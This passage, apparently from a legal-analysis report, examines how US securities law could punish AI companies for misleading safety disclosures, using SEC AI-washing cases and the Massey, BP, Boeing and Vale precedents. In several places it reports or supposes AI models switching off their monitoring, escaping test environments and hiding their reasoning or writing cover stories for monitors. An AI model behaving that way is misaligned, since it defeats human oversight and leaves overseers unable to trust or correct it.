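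The Court also said that a company does not have to reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. This limit should help AI companies, whose safety staff often disagree. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but the Ninth Circuit has applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 since 2017.

Silence is usually safer than any of these. The unanimous ruling in *Macquarie* concerned only Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misstatements. The Court left open whether the parts of the rule on fraudulent schemes and practices could cover pure silence. Under Rule 10b-5(b), a listed company that hides an agent's escape runs little risk if it has never mentioned how it controls its agents, but more if it has published one incomplete sentence on the subject.

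### Three sentences about safety

Suppose a listed AI company let its engineers use a new model last month before it had finished testing the model's safety. The tests then showed that the model sometimes switches off its own monitoring, and most of the safety team advised against releasing it. The company publishes three sentences that mention none of this.

| Rule | Vague: "Safety guides everything we do." | Precise: "We finish our safety tests before staff use a new model." | Opinion: "We believe our newest model is safe to release." |
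|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that have already happened | Too general to imply that nothing has gone wrong | A warning that staff "could" use an untested model would also mislead | A warning that the model "might" evade monitoring would also mislead |
| Cautionary language and the safe harbor | No forecast to protect | No protection for a present fact | Little protection, because the company is judging the model as it is now |
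| Puffery | Probably a complete defense | No defense, because records can disprove it | A weak defense, because it concerns one model and one decision |
| Opinions (*Omnicare*) | Little effect | Not an opinion | Misleading if investors would expect the tests to support it |
| Silence (*Macquarie*) | Probably lawful to leave the tests out | No defense, because the sentence is false | A weak defense, because the company chose to speak about the model's safety |

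The precise sentence gives investors the best basis for a suit, and a suit over the vague one would probably fail. The opinion could support a suit on these facts, but not if the tests had gone well and only one researcher had objected. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would still have to prove the other elements, including materiality and scienter.

### The doubts that Axios reported

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult, "if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests," and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written cover stories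 for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

The report does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone who bought its shares. Mills's sources describe the two companies together, so an investor would first have to show which company's models had resisted control, and when. Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, which was shortly before trading began on November 19. A test that went wrong in early November might make the statement false if it revealed a failure of a different kind or scale from those Anthropic had already reported, but one that went wrong on November 20 could not.

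The investor would also need the wording of the final prospectus, not just the October draft that newspapers quoted, because Anthropic filed at least three amendments and could have added facts in any of them. If the final version still warned that models used inside the company "could" end up operating outside its intended controls, a court would ask whether one already had. It would be harder to base a claim on the hidden reasoning, because Anthropic had reported in October that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives.

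The employees' doubts would be weaker evidence than the test results. Under *Omnicare*, staff doubts matter only if they undermine an opinion the company has expressed. Risk factors are pessimistic by design, so the investor would need to find a passage elsewhere in the prospectus where Anthropic expressed confidence about releasing its next models. Doubts among a few researchers would probably not make that passage misleading, but a written recommendation against release from the people responsible for testing might.

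A plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to show what Anthropic's executives knew. Mills reports that several employees of frontier AI companies think their executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are. That would help the defense, because executives who did not grasp the danger are less likely to have acted with scienter.

Anthropic's reply to Axios was also a public statement by a listed company. A spokesperson said the company had been clear that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." If Anthropic had already decided to slow down, the word "may" alone could have misled investors. But the spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, so the reply did not present slowing down as hypothetical.

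### The training delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January," to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had at the time.

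Investors may already have known part of this. Anthropic's S-1 of October 26 disclosed the delay that the company attributed to protection against weight theft, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported that day. Amodei may have been describing the same delay, since his dates could mean that Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January, which it could have decided to do before filing. His dates could also describe a second delay.

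If there was only one delay, Anthropic disclosed it before the IPO, and the remaining question is whether it gave investors the full reason. Investors who read that the delay was for protection against theft would not have learned that the company also wanted better alignment before training its next model. Leaving that out could be a half-truth, but only if alignment was already part of the reason when the prospectus became final.

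If there were two delays, the date of the second decision matters most. Anthropic could not have disclosed a decision it made after the IPO. If it decided earlier, investors could argue that Item 303 required the prospectus to cover the delay as a known uncertainty. The prospectus also warns, in EconoTimes's summary, that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors. Investors could argue that safety measures had already slowed it a second time. Anthropic could answer that it had told investors about an earlier delay of the same kind. That is a better answer than Facebook had, because Facebook disclosed hacking, which was a different problem from the misuse it left out. Training schedules, board papers and bookings of computing power should show when Anthropic decided.

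Amodei made materiality easier to argue by calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Anyone who bought at the IPO would therefore struggle to show a loss or argue that hiding the delay had inflated the price. People who sold between November 19 and November 30 might have a better complaint, since Rule 10b-5 also protects sellers who miss out on good news. But one morning's rise is weak evidence of what the delay was worth, because Amodei announced other measures in the same essay and rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

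The essay's statements carry different legal risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the pause if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is a forecast, so the safe harbor would probably cover it, unless a court decided that an essay published 11 days after the listing was still connected with the IPO. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely," and added that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. To challenge that opinion, an investor would have to show that Amodei did not hold it or that he left out facts undercutting its basis.

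The statement most open to legal challenge is his denial that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. It is precise, it concerns the past, and he made it while the shares were publicly traded. Internal messages or minutes would prove it false if they showed that a particular incident had prompted the decision. General doubts among staff, like those Axios reported, would not be enough.

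## What has the SEC punished as "AI washing"?

Since March 2024 the SEC has pursued AI washing, which means misleading investors or customers about what a company's AI does or whether it uses AI at all. The defendants have been small, and records of how their products worked could usually show whether the claims were true. No known SEC case has been based on a claim like Amodei's about why an AI company made a safety decision.

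### From a tip to a penalty

An SEC case can start with a tip, a news story or something odd that staff notice in a filing. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September, the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals and closed 1,095 investigations without action, according to Orrick (2026). It filed 456 enforcement actions that year, fewer than one for every hundred tips.

SEC staff can ask for documents informally, but they need a formal order to issue subpoenas. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the power to approve those orders from the enforcement director. If staff think they have a case, they usually send a Wells notice, which describes the charges they plan to recommend and invites a reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to sue or accept a settlement, in which the defendant typically neither admits nor denies the findings. Since the Supreme Court's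 *Jarkesy* decision in 2024, defendants have had a right to a jury in fraud cases where the SEC seeks a fine.

The SEC does not always have to prove scienter. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act bans obtaining money through a material misstatement in the sale of securities, and negligence is enough to violate it. Most courts do not let private investors sue under that section. If engineers knew that agents had escaped from a test environment and the person writing the prospectus never asked them, the SEC could argue that the company was negligent.

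If the SEC wins, it can obtain an order to stop the violation, a fine, the return of profits from the fraud and a ban on executives running listed companies. It can't imprison anyone or order a company to withdraw an unsafe model, but a settlement may require the company to hire an outside consultant to review its procedures.

### The cases of 2024

The first two cases were against investment advisers. Delphia said it used clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed between 2019 and 2023. According to the SEC's order, Delphia admitted to agency inspectors in 2021 that it had not used the data this way, but it kept making the claim. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

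The SEC routinely inspects investment advisers. Selling shares does not subject an AI developer to similar inspections, so the SEC would need another way to learn that a claim about Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests was false.

In June 2024 the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a hiring startup that advertised AI for finding job candidates from underrepresented groups. It alleged that she had raised at least $21 million by lying about Joonko's customers and revenue and backing up the lies with forged bank statements. The alleged lies were mainly about the business rather than its AI. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. The SEC called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords." *The First Real Test*, a survey of AI cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes that phrase as a fair description of the SEC's approach.

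The same was true of AllHere, which built a chatbot for schools. The Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against AllHere's founder, who allegedly inflated the company's revenue and customer list.

Kubient is a closer precedent for a case about safety claims. This small advertising company told investors in its IPO documents that its AI product, KAI, had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed "no actual data." A company that put invented safety test results in a prospectus would be doing much the same thing. Kubient's chief executive pleaded guilty in a related accounting case, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day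 in prison. The SEC also charged the finance chief and the head of the board's audit committee.

In October 2024, an investment adviser called Rimar, its parent company, its chief executive and a board member settled SEC charges that included making false claims about automated trading with AI. The penalties totaled $310,000. Seward & Kissel (2024) describe the settlement without naming Rimar.

### Hidden workers at Presto and Nate

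Presto Automation, which was listed on Nasdaq until September 2024, sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025) reports the SEC's finding that, for a time, another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had deployed. Presto had not told investors this. It later switched to its own technology and claimed this had eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people still had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

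Presto paid no fine when it settled in January 2025 (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). NYU SEED, a database of SEC cases, lists among the charges Section 17(a)(2) and Rule 13a-15, which requires listed companies to have procedures that get important information to the people who write their disclosures.

In 2021 the SEC used Rule 13a-15 by itself against First American, a title insurer. The company's security staff had found a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but had not told the executives who later spoke to the public about it. First American paid about $488,000. The SEC did not have to show that anyone had lied. The same approach would suit a listed AI company whose executives are not told that its researchers saw an agent escape.

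The most serious AI-washing allegations concern Nate, a private company whose shopping app was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. The SEC (2025) charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with raising over $42 million through false claims about AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" and succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The government alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate and gave investors' orders priority so the app would seem to run smoothly.

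Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that these were the first AI-washing actions by either agency under the new Trump administration. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the parallel criminal charges, and the court scheduled a conference in that case for November 5, 2026. Quinn Emanuel expects the case to be the first real test of AI-washing law, since earlier defendants settled or pleaded guilty. But a verdict may offer little guidance on closer cases, because if the government proves that people placed nearly every order, the jury will not have to decide how much automation an "AI" product needs.

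Presto and Nate allegedly hid people who were doing the AI's work. Frontier AI companies might be tempted to do the reverse and overstate human involvement. For example, a developer might tell investors that people review its agents' most dangerous actions when another model does nearly all the reviewing. Staff lists and approval logs would expose that claim, just as call-center records could expose Nate's.

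### Cases since late 2025

The more recent cases mostly involve ordinary theft, with AI used to attract victims. In December 2025 the SEC sued a group of supposed crypto-trading platforms and investment clubs that allegedly took at least $14 million from people they lured with AI-generated investment tips. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reported a similar suit over two shell companies that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors in a fake AI trading platform. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reported losses of more than $15 million from fake AI trading schemes.

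Quinn Emanuel also lists an April 2026 indictment of officers of an AI business-automation company, apparently iLearningEngines, for misleading investors about its finances.

On September 30, 2026, the SEC sued an advisory firm that ran funds for people who wanted to invest in OpenAI or SpaceX before they went public. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026) reports that the firm and its owner allegedly took at least $1.27 million. The SEC did not accuse OpenAI or SpaceX of wrongdoing.

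| Case | Defendant's business | Main subject of the false or misleading claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Small investment adviser | Use of AI | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Small investment adviser | Use and capability of AI | $175,000 |
| Joonko, 2024 | Private startup | Customers and revenue | Civil and criminal charges against founder |
| Kubient, 2024 | Small listed company | Capability and revenue | Prison for chief executive |
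| Rimar, 2024 | Small investment adviser | Use of AI | $310,000 in penalties |
| AllHere, 2024 | Private startup | Customers and revenue | Criminal charges against founder |
| Presto, 2025 | Small listed company | Ownership of AI and human labor | Order without a fine |
| Nate, 2025 | Private startup | Human labor | Civil and criminal charges against founder |
| Fake trading platforms, 2025–26 | Shell companies | Existence of AI trading | SEC suits |
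| iLearningEngines, 2026 | Formerly listed company | Finances | Criminal charges against officers |

None of these cases concerned whether an AI system was dangerous, and none was against a frontier AI company. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence of the SEC's attitude than it looks, because few developers of frontier models had publicly traded shares until SpaceX listed in June 2026, and because SEC cases are slow. Presto made its last misleading statement in May 2023 and settled 20 months later. At that pace, a case over Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus would come in mid-2028.

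### The inquiry into OpenAI

The SEC has reportedly investigated one frontier AI company, OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. The agency had subpoenaed the company in December and wanted internal communications from current and former officials and directors.

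Deceiving a board is not in itself securities fraud, so the SEC would have had to connect what Altman told the directors with what buyers of OpenAI's shares heard. It had a sale to examine, because OpenAI's employees were preparing to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion when the crisis began.

OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not check how WilmerHale reached that conclusion. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right and investors heard the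 same information, the SEC's inquiry could have become its first case over AI safety claims.

The SEC has announced no charges against OpenAI over the episode. It usually says nothing when it drops an investigation, so this one may be among the 1,095 matters it closed in fiscal 2025, or it may still be open.

### Enforcement under Paul Atkins

Atkins became chairman in April 2025, and the SEC has brought fewer cases since. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the last three fiscal years:

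| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $1.3 billion (adjusted) | $343 million |
| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The adjusted figure for 2025 excludes the judgments in an old $8 billion Ponzi case and amounts that defendants had paid in other cases. In the results that the SEC (2026) published in November, Atkins said that case counts and fines are not "the only or most telling measures" of success. He has a point, since one good case against a large company could deter more fraud than fifty paperwork cases. But the fall in penalties gives companies less reason to fear the agency. Civil penalties for fiscal 2026 total less than 0.03% of the valuation at which OpenAI is trying to sell shares.

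The SEC is also concentrating on individuals. Two-thirds of its new standalone cases in fiscal 2026 charged at least one person. In the first half of that year, cases against only companies or other entities fell to a record-low 22% of the total, according to Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026). A personal fine or ban could worry an AI company's founder more than a corporate penalty would, but it is harder to obtain when knowledge of a safety problem is spread across several teams.

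In February 2025, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose work includes AI washing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. WilmerHale expects a newer Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to help the SEC's own staff spot anomalies and review documents faster, so it is less relevant here than its name suggests. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI in general.

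These offices belong to a division that has lost hundreds of employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Its director, Margaret Ryan, resigned in March 2026 after about six months, and David Woodcock took over in May. Commissioners have left too, including Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat, in January, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

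Four days after Anthropic published its S-1, Woodcock said that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" if investors do not get accurate information. In *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, Prentice (2026) connected the remarks with fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. Woodcock named no company and, in the published interview, did not mention the safety of AI models.

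EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) describes two nonbinding documents on what companies should tell investors about AI. In June 2024, SEC staff said companies should have a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and explain how their boards oversee it. SEC staff also use comment letters to question companies' statements about AI, according to the securities lawyer Mayme Donohue.

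### Could the SEC bring a safety case?

Quinn Emanuel's survey supports the view that the SEC could punish false safety claims without new law. The firm groups the AI cases with earlier ones involving Theranos, whose blood analyzer could perform only a few of the tests it advertised, and Nikola, which filmed a prototype truck rolling down a slope as if it were driving. In each case, a company told investors that its technology did something it did not do. "Our monitoring stops agents from reaching the internet" is the same sort of claim. If logs show that the monitoring regularly failed, the SEC would not need a theory of AI safety to prove the statement false.

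The comparison works less well for broad claims. The SEC could disprove Nate's automation rate by counting orders, but researchers disagree about how to measure whether a model is "aligned". The best evidence may be the model's own written reasoning, which it may have learned to disguise. The SEC would probably avoid challenging such a claim and look for a number, a date or a test that the company had described wrongly.

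Lack of expertise is a less serious obstacle for the SEC than a shortage of staff. The SEC did not need its own medical laboratory to sue Theranos, and it can hire experts or rely on company employees who know what happened. But a frontier AI company could produce millions of documents and contest every one of the SEC's technical claims, and the SEC would need enough staff to review and respond to all of it.

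The agency's priorities are a larger obstacle. Woodcock describes his approach as "back to basics," emphasizing fraud and harm to ordinary investors. A false safety claim fits that description if the share price collapses when the truth comes out, but fits badly if the danger falls on outsiders or investors don't mind. Cases based on Rule 13a-15 alone look especially unlikely. Republican commissioner Hester Peirce objected when the SEC used that rule against the game company Activision Blizzard in 2023. The current leadership has also criticized its predecessors' "novel legal theories," in a statement published in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

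The SEC's political independence is harder to judge. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to coordinate their priorities with the White House. The following month he pardoned Nikola's founder, whom a jury had convicted of fraud. An administration that wants American AI companies to beat China's might discourage a case that would embarrass one of them, or encourage a case against a company it dislikes. Defendants would then have reason to call even a well-founded case about safety claims political, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were right because the commissioners vote on charges in private.

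## How have false safety claims been punished in other industries?

The SEC and private investors have sued over what companies said about dangerous mines, aircraft and dams, and about the size of an oil spill. The four best-documented cases followed disasters that killed 656 people in total.

| | Massey Energy | BP | Boeing | Vale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Coal mine explosion, April 2010 | Oil rig explosion and spill, April 2010 | Two 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | Dam collapse, January 2019 |
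| Deaths | 29 | 11 | 346 | 270 |
| Who brought the case | Investors | SEC | SEC and, separately, investors | SEC |
| Time from (first) disaster to settlement | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 11 months with the SEC | 4 years 2 months |
| Amount | $265 million | $525 million | $201 million to the SEC; investors' suit unresolved | $55.9 million |

### Wrong numbers at Massey and BP

Massey was the fourth-largest coal producer in the United States. After a fire killed two of its miners in 2006, it agreed to have a board committee report regularly on safety and began telling investors that it had reformed. As evidence, it cited only its rate of nonfatal injuries that kept miners from their normal work. Massey reported a rate of 1.67 for 2009, its best ever.

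In *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia described investors' allegations about the Upper Big Branch mine. The investors said regulators cited the mine more than 500 times in 2009 and shut down parts of it 54 times, and that guards warned managers when an inspector arrived. Miners testified that the company discouraged injured workers from filing the paperwork needed for their injuries to be counted. Five months after the mine exploded, Massey raised its 2009 injury rate to 2.33 and blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. The pay of two senior executives had depended partly on that rate.

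The first investor sued 24 days after the explosion. The judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2012, and Massey's new owner agreed to pay $265 million in December 2013. The investors' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow, says in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* that Massey's market value fell by more than $3 billion, so the settlement covered less than a tenth of the loss.

After its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico began, BP gave investors a false figure for the flow. In three reports filed within a week, it said that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking. The SEC (2012) alleged that BP's internal data showed possible rates as high as 146,000 barrels a day, though that was the top of a range and not a best estimate. A government team later estimated the flow at more than ten times BP's figure.

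The $525 million penalty was the third-largest in the SEC's history at the time, according to its enforcement director, Khuzami, in *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP*. ThinkAdvisor's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion in Gulf Spill; SEC Levies Huge Penalty* (2012) reported that BP agreed to pay the government $4.5 billion that day, most of it to settle criminal charges. The SEC penalty was less than an eighth of that amount, but slightly more than the other three companies' payments combined.

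### Boeing's reassurances

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. A faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly before the first crash, in Indonesia.

A month later, Boeing announced that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already found that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue," and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Six weeks after the second crash, in Ethiopia, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that "there was no surprise or gap" in the plane's certification process. The SEC found that he knew of information that called this into question.

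Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC accused them only of negligence, a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in the words of its order, as quoted by NYU SEED.

The investors who sued in April 2019 had to show scienter. In *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation* (2022), Judge John Tharp of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined 49 statements and let the investors sue over 11. He dismissed all the claims about statements from the weeks after the first crash. Some of those statements were misleading, he wrote, but the investors had not shown what Muilenburg knew when he made them.

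In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, found in a simulator that MCAS could switch on at much lower speeds than he had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." He allegedly did not correct what he had told the FAA, and he urged it to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. Muilenburg allegedly learned of the messages in February 2019, and the surviving claims all concern statements made after that.

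Massey's directors were in a weaker position because their safety committee received reports on violations. The judge inferred that they had known the company's claims were misleading or had recklessly ignored the evidence. Similarly, detailed reports on failed safety tests help an AI company's board supervise the company better, but make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about the failures.

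### Vale's safety certificates

Vale, a Brazilian iron-ore producer, told investors that all its dams had certificates of stability. Shearman's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges* reports the SEC's allegation that Vale obtained the certificates by using unreliable data and concealing material information from the dams' safety auditors. The complaint, as excerpted by NYU SEED, also alleges that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to get the certificates. Cooley PubCo notes a further allegation that Vale had known since at least 2003 that the Brumadinho dam was dangerously fragile.

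The SEC sued Vale in April 2022 and announced a $55.9 million settlement 11 months later in *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). The settlement was about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion that Vale lost in market value after the collapse. Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023) reports that the agency agreed not to oppose Vale's motion to dismiss the claims of intentional fraud, so no court decided whether Vale had intended to deceive anyone.

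The allegations are relevant to AI companies that cite outside testing. A company could truthfully say that an independent evaluator tested its model before release and still mislead investors if it had hidden its worst results from the evaluator.

### Which claims were specific enough?

The rulings on Massey and Boeing came early in each case, so they establish only which claims investors could pursue.

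| Statement | Could investors sue? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing: "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | No | Puffery and opinion |
| Boeing: "full confidence in the safety of the 737 MAX" | No | Too vague to matter to investors, who knew of both crashes |
| Boeing: "MCAS does not control the airplane in normal flight" | Yes | A technical claim that Forkner's messages called into question |
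| Boeing: "no surprise or gap" in certification | Yes | Muilenburg allegedly knew that staff had misled the FAA |
| Massey: its injury rates | Yes | Massey later corrected them |
| Massey: a "recognized industry leader in safety" | Yes | Safety records could prove it false |
| Massey: violations "occur from time to time" | Yes | Regulators had cited its mines far more often than this suggested |

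Tharp also allowed claims over some of Muilenburg's forecasts. In June 2019 the FAA's acting head privately told Muilenburg to slow down his talk of progress. Days later, Muilenburg said publicly that Boeing still aimed to return the plane to service by the end of the summer. Boeing had warned investors about possible delays, but Tharp held that the warnings did not protect the company because the risk had already materialized.

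The decisions on "industry leader" and "as safe as any airplane" are hard to reconcile, since both statements compare a company with its rivals. The Massey judge stressed that the company had tied safety to its profits and that its record could be compared with national averages. Tharp thought investors discount such reassurances, especially after two crashes. Courts could split the same way over an AI developer that calls its safety work "industry-leading." Investors do better when they sue over statements about a particular event. In 2022 a New York judge let investors in the coal company Peabody sue over statements about a fire at one mine but dismissed the rest of their claims, according to Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*.

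A month after Tharp dismissed the "as safe as any airplane" claim, the SEC penalized Boeing over the same words, probably because it tied the slogan to a specific omission, the internal finding about MCAS. The SEC's lighter burden on intent does not explain the different outcome, because the SEC must also show that a statement was material. Boeing also settled, so no judge tested the SEC's theory. A regulator may therefore get a settlement over a broad safety claim that would fail in a private suit, but the settlement is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

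Massey argued that it had hidden nothing, because its citations were on the regulator's public website. The judge declined to decide at that stage whether investors could have pieced together the company's record from the site, but she said they would not have learned there about the warnings of inspectors' visits. An AI company that publishes a long system card could make a similar argument, and its case would be stronger if the card described the failure at issue.

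### Linking the loss to the lie

A disaster usually lowers a company's share price, but investors can recover only the part of the loss that a falsehood caused. Massey's shares fell 11.4% the day after the explosion. The judge accepted that the explosion itself could count as the cause of investors' losses, because it was the danger Massey had allegedly concealed.

Tharp took a narrower view of the second Boeing crash, finding that it did not expose a lie because Boeing had never said that another crash could not happen. Based on the investors' allegations, he found that the publication of Forkner's messages in October 2019 did expose one. Boeing's shares fell 6.79% that day, a Friday, and another 3.76% the following Monday.

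Investors suing as a class also need a method for calculating everyone's losses. In private litigation against BP in 2015, the Fifth Circuit allowed a class action over the company's statements about the size of its oil spill, brought by people who bought shares after the spill began. It did not allow one by earlier buyers over BP's claims to have improved safety, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

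Boeing has benefited from similar reasoning. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investors sued Boeing, challenging 40 statements about safety. The Fourth Circuit reversed certification of their class in July 2026 because their expert had offered only a "menu of options" for measuring damages, according to Jones Day's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Class Certification in Boeing Securities Fraud Case* (2026). In September, Mealey's *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (2026) reported that the investors had asked the court to reconsider.

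The suit over the two crashes has stalled on the same issue. The Seventh Circuit agreed in May to review whether those investors can sue as a class, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026). They claim more than $15 billion, according to Willkie (2026), a law firm that filed a brief supporting Boeing. More than seven years after the first complaint, the suit is unresolved. (Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf reached a separate settlement in 2021.)

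### What would exist before an AI disaster?

All four cases involved a disaster, a fall in the share price and internal records that allegedly contradicted the company's public statements. A false AI safety claim could leave such records without causing a disaster or a fall in the share price. AI developers log their agents' actions and keep test results, alerts and staff messages, and these records may be more complete than any Massey kept about its mines.

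Outsiders would struggle to get those records. Miners testified about Massey's practices at congressional hearings held because of the explosion. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department during a criminal investigation. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 usually cannot demand documents until a judge has refused to dismiss their case, and to avoid dismissal they must already allege specific facts about what executives knew. Without a disaster to bring in investigators, they would probably need a leak or a witness from inside the company.

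A company's share price can fall even when no one has died, as Facebook's did over misused data. But investors have to care about the news. If they learned that a fast-growing AI company had exaggerated its testing, they might conclude that it would reach the market sooner, and the price might not fall. A private suit would then fail because the investors had no loss. The SEC could still act, since it does not have to prove that investors lost money.

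The disasters also helped to show that the claims were false. Before an accident, a company can cite its accident-free record as evidence that its safeguards work. Testing should reveal routine failures, but a claim about rare catastrophes is harder to disprove because years without an accident prove little either way.

### Missing standards

Outsiders set the safety standards in the mine, aircraft and dam cases. Federal mine regulators define which injuries count toward the rate that Massey reported. The FAA decides how much training pilots need for a new plane, and auditors assess whether a dam is stable. No comparable standard defines when an AI agent is "contained" or a model is "aligned." An accuser would often have to rely on the company's own published thresholds, which the company can rewrite.

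The lack of a standard would not necessarily end a case early. Tharp noted that he had no precise definition of "normal flight," but he still let investors challenge the statement that MCAS did not operate in normal flight. He treated the term's meaning as a factual dispute to settle later. A judge could do the same with an AI company's claim that its test environment was "isolated." At trial, though, real disagreement among experts about the word's meaning would help executives argue that they had believed what they said.

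Official standards did not keep the older companies honest either. Massey allegedly left injuries out of its official count, Forkner allegedly withheld information from the FAA, and Vale allegedly misled its own auditors. But the standards let investigators identify what each company should have counted or disclosed. An AI developer that designs its own safety test, runs it and reports the score can choose an easier test without breaking any rule.

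## Can shareholders sue over safety claims?

Shareholders of an AI company can sue as investors or on behalf of the company. As investors, they can claim that a falsehood made them buy or sell at the wrong price. They usually do this through a securities class action, which one investor brings for everyone who traded while the falsehood affected the price. They can also bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, against directors who failed to supervise it. As of early December 2026, there was no known suit of either kind against Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet or Meta over claims about the dangers of their AI models.

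### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 compared

If Anthropic's prospectus contained a false safety claim, investors could sue under both Section 11 and Rule 10b-5, but they would have to prove different things under each.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the faulty registration statement | Anyone who bought or sold the company's securities, including unlisted ones |
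| Whom they can sue | The company, its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriting banks, and experts such as auditors for their own parts | Whoever made the statement or took part in a scheme to deceive |
| Intent | Not needed, though everyone except the company can plead reasonable care | Scienter |
| Reliance | Usually not needed | Needed, but courts can presume it for widely traded shares |
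| Cause of the loss | Defendants must prove that something else caused the fall | Investors must prove that the falsehood caused it |
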